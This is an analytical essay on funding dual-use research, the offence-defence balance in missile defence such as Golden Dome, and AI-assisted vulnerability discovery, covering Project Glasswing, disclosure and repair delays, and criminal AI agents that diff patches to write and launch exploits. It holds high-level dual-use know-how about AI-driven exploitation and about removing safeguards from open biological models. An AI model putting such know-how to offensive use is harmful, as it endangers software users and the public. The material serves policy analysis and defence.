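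The anthrax investigation suggests that attribution may deter less than Moulange hopes. It took years, damaged an innocent man's life and never produced scientific proof of who was responsible, even though the spores came from a strain that relatively few laboratories held. Better attribution tools should help, but the threat of being caught won't deter someone who expects to die, and it can't prevent an accident. Wrongly tracing an attack to a rival state could be worse than finding no match. These are reasons to test the tools hard and treat their results as one piece of evidence, but not good reasons to leave them unbuilt.

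Deciding whether to fund protein design is complicated. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen calls a deep understanding of nature "intrinsically dual use", because people who learn to improve a system by controlling it can usually use the same control to make it worse. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. He also points out that several moderately worrying discoveries can combine into something much more dangerous, which a funder who examines one project at a time could easily miss.

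Nielsen doubts that safeguards built into biological AI models will last. The Arc Institute trained its Evo 2 model on DNA from a wide range of life but left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. The model is very bad at producing viruses that infect humans. But the institute released it openly, so others can train it further, and companies that develop gene therapies have a good commercial reason to do so.

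A single funder who refused to support protein design would barely slow it, because drug companies will pay for it anyway. The same money could do more for defenders if spent on stages that attackers don't need, such as safety trials and factories that can quickly switch from one antibody to another. This would also help shorten the 300-day vaccine timeline in the earlier example, where design took only 30 days.

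Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine safeguards RAND proposes along the path from design to weapon. They would manage access to risky information, make materials harder to obtain, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, there is still time to build the other layers of defense before protein design makes attacks much easier.

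### How far to trust the forecasts

The selective view depends on people being able to answer these questions well enough, and the evidence on expert forecasts is discouraging. Matheny cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked experts' predictions about world events over 20 years and found that many were not much better than chance. Physicists have also badly misjudged their own inventions. Nielsen recalls that the designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly thought one of its ingredients would be inert.

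People can get better at forecasting. IARPA ran tournaments in which people predicted real events, and found that the average of many judgements was usually more accurate than one expert's. Averaging the judgements of the people with the best records was more accurate still. Most institutions decide through unstructured discussion, which may be one of the worst methods.

It isn't clear how well forecasters' success in tournaments carries over to new technology. A tournament question might ask whether a government will fall by December, so forecasters soon learn whether they were right. The effects of a research programme may take 20 years to appear, and secrecy may hide them even then. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) write that AI could improve both detection and the weapons themselves.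 After five workshops with experts, they proposed an agenda for further research.

However, a test doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. In the example from the start of the discussion, nine of the ten invented projects each do 2 units of good and the tenth does 8 units of harm. A test with a 50% chance of catching the harmful project is better than funding everything if it wrongly rejects fewer than 22% of the good ones. If the harmful project would do 20 units of harm, funding everything would do more harm than good, so the test has to beat funding nothing. It does if it wrongly rejects fewer than 44% of the good ones, leaving aside its own cost. If the harmful project would do more than 36 units of harm, this test can't beat funding nothing, even if it never rejects a good project.

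How reliable a forecast must be therefore depends on how bad the worst project could be. Carefully reviewing every new fire-resistant board would mostly delay useful products. For research that could start a pandemic, a mediocre test may be better than none, but funding none of this research may be safer than funding whatever passes the test.

Funders can also make the forecasts easier. They could first ask whether an independent team will be able to copy a method within two years, which can be checked, and then ask whether the method will favour attackers in the long run. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different backgrounds, which works best if funders release the money in stages. The sponsors of DEEP VZN, for example, could have paid first for local laboratories that detect outbreaks in people and decided later whether anyone needed a list of the most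 dangerous viruses.

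## How rivals respond to defences

Matheny asked his managers how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret their work. But a rival can understand a defence correctly and still have good reason to fear it. A country whose defences remove its fear of retaliation can threaten rivals more freely, and those rivals may respond with more weapons or an earlier attack.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how this can happen even among states that want peace. Someone who puts bars on their windows alarms only burglars, but many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Peaceful intentions don't solve the problem, because no government can promise that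 its successors will share them.

The danger depends on whether other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis combined the two conditions to describe four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive forces look like offensive ones** | The most dangerous world, with arms races and reasons to strike first | States alarm one another but can all be fairly safe |
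| **Defensive forces look different** | States can arm without alarming others, but aggression may succeed | The safest world |

Jervis thought most of history was closest to the top right of the table. Europe before 1914 behaved as if it were in the top left, because its leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. He argued that they could have lived in the safest world if they had understood the weapons they already had.

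"Advantage" can refer to cost or to timing. Cost affects arms races. Suppose each side can offset £1 of its rival's new arms by spending 50p. If one side adds £100 million, the other responds with £50 million, the first with £25 million, and so on, until their combined added spending levels off at £200 million. If offsetting £1 costs £1.20, each response is larger than the last and spending keeps rising. Timing affects crises, because a state that would do much better by striking first may not wait to find out whether its rival means to attack.

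Defence is easiest to tell from offence when it can't move. A fort can't accompany an invading army, whereas Egypt used air-defence missiles to protect its army when it attacked Israel in 1973. But even a fort can help an aggressor. Jervis quotes Churchill's report that in 1936 the German foreign minister expected Central European countries to change their policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because France would no longer be able to help them by invading Germany.

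### Why a missile shield can reward striking first

Nuclear states deter attacks mainly by threatening to retaliate. Jervis pointed out that this reverses the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". Missiles that can survive an attack and destroy the attacker's cities are defensive, because a state can credibly threaten to use them only in reply. A shield over cities is offensive, because it takes away the other side's ability to retaliate. Nielsen adds that a retaliatory force is hard to classify, since much depends on a country's military doctrine and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

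In an invented example, country B has 200 nuclear missiles, and country A could destroy 160 of them in a surprise attack. The first 40 missiles to land on A would each kill a million people. Later ones would kill 125,000 each, because the biggest cities would already be gone. A then builds a shield that can engage 40 missiles and stops 90% of those, or 36.

| Outcome for country A | Without the shield | With the shield |
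|---|---|---|
| B attacks first with all 200 missiles | 60 million deaths | 55.5 million deaths |
| A attacks first and B retaliates with its last 40 | 40 million deaths | 4 million deaths |
| Chance of an attack by B above which A loses fewer people by striking first | 67% | 7% |

A's shield barely helps against a full attack by B, but it stops most of a retaliation weakened by A's first strike. Without the shield, A's leaders would have to be fairly sure that B was about to attack before they could expect a first strike to save any of their own people. With it, suspecting an attack might be enough. B's leaders can work this out too, so in a crisis they have more reason to fire before they lose their missiles.

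In calmer times, B can restore its threat by making sure that 76 missiles survive instead of 40. It could hide more of them in submarines, which would make nobody less safe than before the shield. But if it built more missiles instead, and A could still destroy four-fifths of its arsenal, B would need 380 missiles in total. A full attack would then land 344 missiles on A, compared with 200 before the shield.

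The example assumes that A can find and destroy most of B's missiles, and that A's leaders would trust a shield they had never used in a nuclear war. Both assumptions are doubtful when the rival has many submarines, as Russia does. A small nuclear power has more reason to worry, because a surprise attack might leave it with only a few missiles.

### Limiting defences by treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. Jervis says one reason for the agreement was the fear that a country would take its own population "out of hostage". Some arms controllers who opposed shields over cities were happy to have them over missile silos, because shielding the silos protected the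 ability to retaliate.

Rivals had agreed to limit defences before. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left American bases easier to attack, but also less useful for attacking Japan.

The Soviet Union kept the missile defence around Moscow that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted. Britain responded by spending about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and tougher warheads, so that its small nuclear force could still get through. Both superpowers still added thousands of warheads in the decade after the treaty, which shows that states have reasons to build missiles other than a rival's defences.

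President Reagan announced a much more ambitious plan in 1983, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to protect the country from a large nuclear attack with partly space-based weapons. According to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026), the Clinton administration ended the programme ten years and $30 billion later because it wasn't technologically feasible. The programme still affected arms control. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down because Reagan wouldn't confine the programme to the laboratory. The setback was temporary, and the following year they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

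The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, saying it needed protection from smaller hostile states. Russia then abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it had also just agreed to cut its deployed warheads by more than half. In 2018 President Putin unveiled weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal. The United States then had 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Putin may have wanted the weapons anyway, but if he meant what he said, he was responding to defences the United States might build later.

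### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a shield against missile attacks from any country, including Russia and China. His reason, quoted in WMUK's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), was that over 40 years the threat had become "more intense and complex" as rivals developed new ways to deliver weapons. On this view, rivals had improved their weapons even while America had almost no shield, so America had gained little by holding back.

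Trump first put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now says $185 billion over ten years. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The office, which analyses spending for Congress, hadn't seen the Pentagon's design, so it priced a hypothetical system that would do roughly what Trump had ordered. Its estimate and Guetlein's may describe quite different shields. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the office received its first briefing from the programme only five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September.

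Interceptors in orbit account for about 60% of the budget office's total. Without them the cost falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), but Trump specifically asked for them in his order. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that all 7,800 could engage only ten targets at once. Orbiting interceptors keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment.

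These figures give a rough measure of the offence-defence balance. The orbiting layer costs about $743 billion, or $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. If a rival could add a missile for $200 million (an invented price), the defender would have to spend about $370 for every dollar the rival spent. This estimate uses the layer's average cost, and a better design might be much cheaper. But even if the Pentagon cut the cost a hundredfold, the extra missile would still cost less than the defence against it.

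The budget office said the strategic effects were unclear because they "hinge on an adversary's perception" of the shield. It also warned that smaller adversaries might build more long-range missiles or find better ways to evade the defence, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Russia and China warned of harm to global stability in a joint statement in May 2025, Reason reports. Their objection is weak evidence by itself, because they would want to keep their leverage over the United States even if the shield made war less likely. The weapons they build are better evidence, but both countries were already modernising their nuclear forces before Trump's order, so it is hard to tell how much Golden Dome has added.

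The plan has since become more modest, at least for now. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would concentrate on attacks by "rogue" nations and on decapitation, a surprise attack meant to kill the country's leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a second stage, due by 2035, that would rely on newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Protecting leaders so that they can order retaliation is similar to protecting missile silos, and should alarm rivals less than a shield over every city. But Russia and China also have to plan for the second stage, and the sensors and command systems built for the first could serve a larger shield.

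They also can't be sure there will be a second stage. Senate appropriators cut the programme's 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, which Benjamin Giltner, an analyst at the Cato Institute, welcomes in *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. He calls the shield "expensive, ineffective, and destabilizing". An ineffective shield can still be destabilising because rivals respond to how well they fear the interceptors might work. It can therefore do more net harm than an effective one, since it can provoke the same response while providing less protection. In November the Congressional Research Service was still asking how Russia and China might respond, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*.

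### What a small shield can do

Supporters can argue for missile defence without claiming that it would stop a full Russian attack. The budget office thought its hypothetical system could engage every missile in an attack by a country such as North Korea, or in a small attack by Russia or China. It added, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that a system could "fully engage" an attack without defeating it. Such a system would also be useful if a crew launched a missile by accident or without permission, since deterrence wouldn't prevent that.

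Such a system could be much cheaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The CBO's Missile Defense* reports that in 2000 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the most extensive version of the Clinton administration's limited plan would cost nearly $49 billion through 2015. A small system might also make a false alarm less dangerous, because a president who expects to stop one or two missiles can wait to see whether a warning is real instead of having to decide on retaliation within minutes.

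Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that two missiles are launched by mistake, and that each would kill a million people. A shield that stops 90% of them would save 1,800 lives a year on average. If a full nuclear war would kill 60 million people, that benefit disappears if the shield raises the annual chance of such a war by 1 in 33,000. The benefit doubles if the shield instead lowers that chance by the same amount by giving more time to check warnings. Nobody can measure a change that small. The case for a small shield is good if rivals believe it will stay small, which the United States could promise more easily under a treaty.

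### Three countries and a wall

The Course Correct's essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* applies this lesson to other defensive technology. Its author argues that people neglect political institutions, and criticises "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that we can stay safe from new technologies mainly by speeding up defences until attacking is no longer worthwhile. The author expects this approach to do some good, but doubts it will deter great powers and thinks it could make a rare catastrophe more likely.

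The argument rests on the essay's numerical example of the border walls and the secret biological weapons. Countryland is a flat country whose neighbours are mountainous Nationplace and coastal Stateground. To seize half of Nationplace, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace spent on defence, a balance of 3:1. To seize the whole country, it would have to spend only as much as Nationplace (1:1), because Nationplace has too few people to defend everything. Nationplace could seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need to spend to stop it, a balance of 1:6.

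The essay multiplies the balances for the two half-country invasions to get a "compound" balance for the pair:

**3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2**

Since the result is below one, the author concludes that both countries have a reason to attack. Countryland then builds impenetrable walls, which raise the balance against Nationplace's invasion from 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance becomes 3 × 1 = 3, and both countries now prefer to defend.

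But Stateground is the neighbour with the biological weapons, and behind the walls it no longer needs expensive protection against its own disease. The essay supposes that the compound balance between these two countries falls to 1:50, and takes the geometric mean of both pairs, √(3 × 1/50), or about 1/4. The system as a whole now favours attack, even though Countryland has made itself safer from one neighbour.

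The multiplication shows less than the essay claims. Each balance compares one country's attack with the other country's defence, but a government choosing between the two has to compare its own cost of attack with its own cost of defence. Governments facing the same ratios could make very different choices, as these invented costs show.

| Cost in £ billions | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Countryland's attack | 30 | 30 |
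| Nationplace's defence | 10 | 10 |
| Nationplace's attack | 8 | 40 |
| Countryland's defence | 48 | 240 |
| **Who finds attack cheaper than defence** | **Both** | **Countryland only** |

The balances are 3:1 and 1:6 in both cases, so their product is one half. A product below one guarantees that at least one of the countries would find attack cheaper than its own defence, but it doesn't establish which one, or that either would attack. Even a cheap invasion is a bad idea if the conquered land is worth less than the war costs, or if the victim's allies would join in.

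A worse problem with averaging across pairs of countries is that friendly pairs can hide a dangerous one. Suppose Countryland also has two friendly neighbours, each with a compound balance of 10:1. Adding them raises the geometric mean from about 0.24 to 1.6, so the system appears to favour defence, although Stateground's weapons are just as dangerous as before. According to the essay, the right way to combine conflicts is an open question, and one possibility is to weight them by the harm they would do.

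Weighting by probability as well gives a more useful answer. Suppose the walls cut the annual chance of an invasion that would kill 20,000 people from 5% to 1%, which saves 800 lives a year on average. If a biological attack would kill 5 million, the walls do more harm than good once they raise its annual chance by more than 0.016 percentage points. The essay is right that a defence against one enemy can help another enemy, and that a small chance of disaster can outweigh a large everyday benefit. Both points hold without its arithmetic, which can't establish how often real defences help another enemy.

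### Does technology move the balance for long?

If the balance between attack and defence hardly ever moves, there is less reason to fear that a new defence will upset it. As evidence that it hardly moves, Tabarrok cites the share of the population killed in war from 1400 to 2013, which varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. He asks what theory of the balance could explain why the death rate was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. No technology after 1650 moved the rate far outside its earlier range.

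His tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that makes either task easier may help both sides. Software needs a separate model, though, because each side is searching for the same flaws.

However, deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offence and defence, because they depend on both how often countries fight and how many people die each time. Ten wars that each kill one person in 1,000 produce the same total as one war that kills one in 100. If deadlier weapons made governments more cautious, the death rate could stay level even though the technology had changed completely. A strong defence can also make a war bloodier, as it did on the Western Front, where neither side could break through.

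More direct evidence suggests that the balance between attack and defence has moved many times. According to the historians Jervis quotes, fortresses grew stronger than the weapons used against them from the twelfth century, until firearms gave attackers the advantage at the end of the fifteenth. Defenders regained much of their advantage in the seventeenth century. Mobile artillery helped attackers in the nineteenth, trenches helped defenders in the First World War, and tanks helped attackers in the Second. Each advantage eventually disappeared, which fits the claim that technology rarely moves the balance for long. But some advantages lasted for generations, and even one that lasts a few years can give an attacker enough time to conquer a continent.

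The series also cannot rule out a rare disaster. If a weapon had a 0.5% chance of killing a third of humanity each year, there would be a 70% chance of no such disaster in 70 years. Peace between nuclear powers since 1945 is therefore compatible with a large increase in danger. The figures are also dominated by wars between states, so they are weak evidence about individuals, who can kill far more people with modern guns and explosives than they could with a sword.

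Tabarrok's evidence does little to help the case for defensive acceleration. If rivals soon cancel out every advantage, a new defence will provoke neither a lasting shift towards attack nor lasting safety. Supporters have to argue that the balance between attack and defence can be shifted, and then consider how rivals will respond when it shifts.

### Which attackers can respond?

The objection is strongest when a defence weakens something a rival relies on for its own safety. A missile shield over American cities, for example, weakens the nuclear deterrents of Russia and China. Both countries can afford to respond with new missiles, and a war with either could kill tens of millions of people. A funder of military technology should therefore count the rival's likely response against a project from the start.

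A lone attacker's threat to release a virus, by contrast, doesn't protect a population, and peaceful people lose nothing when a defence makes that threat ineffective. The attacker may switch to another target or a different virus, so the defence may prevent less harm than it first appears to. But it doesn't start an arms race among people who would otherwise have been harmless.

Accidents and natural diseases can't feel threatened. A virus may evolve to escape a vaccine, but it won't cause an outbreak sooner because somebody is building a vaccine factory. Rivals barely respond to air filters in schools, fire doors or hospital laboratories.

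However, the purpose of a defence isn't always so obvious from abroad. A government that secretly vaccinated its army against a rare plague would alarm its neighbours, who might reasonably ask whether it planned to use the plague as a weapon. It could reassure them by publishing its reasons, allowing inspections and offering them the vaccine. Reagan similarly offered to share his missile shield with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out that the Americans weren't willing to share even dairy equipment.

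## AI in cyber defence as a test of the claim

A program that finds security flaws in software is the same whether a defender or an attacker runs it, whereas an inspector can often tell a vaccine factory from a weapons plant. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders AI models that are very good at finding these flaws, and published some of the results. Those results test whether speeding up defence makes people safer when attackers can use the same skill.

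A security flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its owner doesn't want, such as reveal passwords or run a stranger's code. Attackers and defenders look for flaws in much the same way. After finding one, a defender has to confirm it, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else, and get everyone who uses the program to install it. An attacker has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and find one valuable computer that still has the flaw.

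### When both sides get better at searching

Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that equal progress in finding flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later. In a simple version of their argument, each side has a probability *p* of finding any given flaw, independently of the other, and defenders immediately repair whatever they find. The chance that only the attacker has the flaw is

**p(1 − p)**

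This is 0.09 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, and peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. Defenders are worst off when both sides search moderately well, because attackers know few flaws if both search badly, and defenders have already repaired most of the flaws that attackers know if both search well.

Defenders can avoid the worst of this by improving first. If they find 90% of flaws while attackers still find 50%, only 5% of flaws are known to attackers but not to defenders. This is the argument for giving defenders a powerful model before anyone else.

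Repairs take time, so suppose defenders close only a share *r* of the flaws they find before an attacker would use them. The chance that a flaw is both known to an attacker and still open is then *p*(1 − *rp*).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (*p*) | All repaired in time | 80% repaired in time | 50% repaired in time | 10% repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
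| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

When both sides get equally better at searching, the danger rises until *p* reaches 1/(2*r*) and falls after that. If defenders fix in time no more than half of the flaws they find, *p* never passes that point, so every equal improvement leaves people more exposed.

Even instant repair may not be enough, since an attacker needs only one flaw. In a program with 100 flaws, attackers would find about nine that defenders miss when *p* is 0.9. For an even chance that attackers find none that defenders miss, both sides would have to find more than 99% of the flaws.

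Programmers also keep adding flaws. If a program gains 100 new flaws a year and its developers remove half of all its flaws each year, the number left at the end of each year settles at 100. If they remove 90%, it settles at about 11. Both figures double if AI helps the developers write twice as much code with the same number of mistakes per line. Developers have one advantage, because they can scan new code before anyone installs it.

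The assumption that the two sides search independently may also be wrong. If they use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws. Attackers will then know of fewer flaws that defenders have missed, which helps defenders who repair quickly. But attackers are also more likely to know about any flaw that is waiting for a repair. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have seen other researchers independently rediscover several flaws that AI tools had found. The developers now plan to release repairs more often instead of saving them up.

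### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. The company claimed that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

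By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, some of them in power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

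OpenAI's Daybreak programme combines vetted access to the company's models with Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes repairs. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that the tool had scanned more than 30,000 collections of code since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had marked over 500,000. OpenAI didn't give the total number of findings, so outsiders can't work out what share were fixed. The company has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders.

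### How large was the head start?

Early access is most valuable if attackers have nothing similar. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, though he offered no comparison of his own. Other critics claim that smaller, openly available models can reproduce some of its findings. Whether they can depends on how much help they get. Judging whether a 50-line function contains a flaw is far easier than finding that function among millions of lines. A fair test would give both models the whole program and the same budget, and count their false alarms.

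Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The Firefox figures suggest a real difference between models, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic on simulated network break-ins in about four months, sooner than Anthropic had expected. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulated attacks. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at one of them, a 32-step break-in to a company network. By August, OpenAI was reporting that its GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulation in 7 of 10 attempts.

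If critics are right about the small models, restricting Mythos achieved less than Anthropic hoped, and repairs are more urgent because attackers could have been finding the same flaws all along.

### From report to repair

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on repairs, from its own search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose maintainers (the people who look after the code) are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the first counts of reports and repairs in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

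| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| **Share of reported flaws repaired** | **6%** | **12%** |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low share. Maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before details become public, some repairs had gone uncounted, and volunteers were overloaded. The first reason no longer covers the early reports. Even if all 629 repairs had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, fewer than 40% of those would have been repaired by November. (Some of the early reports may have been duplicates, which Anthropic later removed from its totals.)

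*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts only 217 repairs, because it relies on entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. It also notes that the ledger's duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and takes this as a sign that other people find the same flaws while reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own finds, so the rise is evidence of poor record-keeping rather than of rediscovery by outsiders.

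Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. At the time, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest ones, and the true average will be much longer.

Companies that own their code have repaired flaws faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's scanning product repaired more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Over a longer period, maintainers repaired 97 of the flaws that Anthropic found and reported in its search of open-source code. The customers had a less capable model than the one used in that search, but their paid staff could change the code without asking anyone.

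### Who does the extra work?

OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects they studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

False alarms make this worse. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sends many reports without that review, including through a scanner it launched in October. VulnCheck found that curl, a data-transfer program used on a huge number of devices, had published 34 reports from the scanner. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws, rated six as minor, and hadn't yet judged the other nine. If each report took three hours to check, they would have spent 57 hours on false alarms and 18 on minor flaws. We can't estimate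 the scanner's overall error rate from one unusually well-examined project, but this example shows that maintainers have to spend time checking false reports.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative tries to reduce this burden by paying security experts to check findings and prepare repairs before a maintainer sees them. Its first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted repairs. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has tried to save time at a later stage. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that paying customers can install AI-written repairs before Canonical's engineers have finished testing them. Doing so closes flaws sooner but may break a working system.

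Users then have to install the fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with around 100 a month in 2025. Administrators have to test and install all of these fixes, but they can start with the flaws that attackers are known to have used. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of such flaws. Promptly fixing just those 200 would stop many attacks, though a flaw joins the list only after somebody has exploited it.

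### Telling people about a flaw

Researchers normally tell a program's maintainers about a flaw in private and publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix is available. The delay gives maintainers time to write the fix and users time to install it. This works well if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding it each month, the chance that they find it within three months is about 3%. At 10% a month, it is about 27%. Better search tools therefore strengthen the case for shorter deadlines, just when maintainers need more time.

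News of a software flaw can also leak before researchers plan to publish it. In November, a research firm called Calif published a flaw in Java, which runs a great deal of business software, earlier than planned because word had got out. Hackaday reports that Oracle and the OpenJDK project released repairs the same afternoon. The month before, word had also leaked of a flaw the firm was holding in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

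Releasing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. As with the publication of biological research, the benefit depends on how quickly defenders can act on the information, so a release that protects a well-run bank can expose a hospital that is slow to install repairs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which attackers would find 10 without help, and defenders find 90 and release repairs. An organisation that installs 80 of the repairs in time is still open to about two of the attackers' original ten flaws, plus about nine that the repairs revealed. It is worse off than before only if attackers exploit all nine. An organisation that installs only 60 in time is open to about four of the original ten and 27 newly revealed flaws, so it is worse off if attackers exploit more than six of the 27.

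### Are attackers catching up?

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports figures from Google's threat researchers, who examined flaws from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

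Some of the exploited flaws were zero-days, which attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. They are the closest real equivalent to the flaws that, in the model, only the attacker knows about. Attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, but the 2026 average includes 22 in August, and before then the rate was only slightly above that of 2025.

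Exploitation of flaws that were already public grew much faster than exploitation of zero-days. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) puts the total number of exploited flaws at 10.5 a month in 2025 and 18 in 2026. Excluding zero-days, the number nearly tripled, from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google thinks AI may be helping attackers turn published patches into exploits. If so, the most dangerous period is between a patch's release and its installation, and finding more flaws does not shorten that period.

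Individual cases fit this explanation. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more followed within a week. Another campaign, in August, hit hundreds of organisations. It began four days after the publication of two flaws in PaperCut, which manages office printers. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) says the attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and choose targets.

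In November Google described a criminal system that did this step without a person. Google had found an unprotected server running a program called exploit_agent, which compared web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that attackers' AI tools currently trade stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

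These figures don't prove that AI caused the increase. Google calls attacks on AI-discovered flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend, and a single criminal campaign can change a monthly count this small. Attackers can also succeed with flaws that nobody has linked to AI. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited one in VMware's vCenter, which manages companies' servers, for more than two months before a fix was available.

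### Practitioners who doubt the danger

MalwareTech, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks people greatly overestimate AI-assisted attacks. *Machine Speed is a lie* points out that attackers automated their work long ago. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds, far faster than any language model could work. Criminals can also buy stolen passwords, ready-made malware and access to company networks cheaply, so most have no reason to build something with AI.

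He accepts that attackers are speeding up, but doubts that AI is the reason. According to the security company CrowdStrike, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they breached to another part of the network. That time had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He also notes that Mythos Preview failed in 7 of 10 attempts on the AI Security Institute's simulated network, which had no defenders and was vulnerable by design. He estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers.

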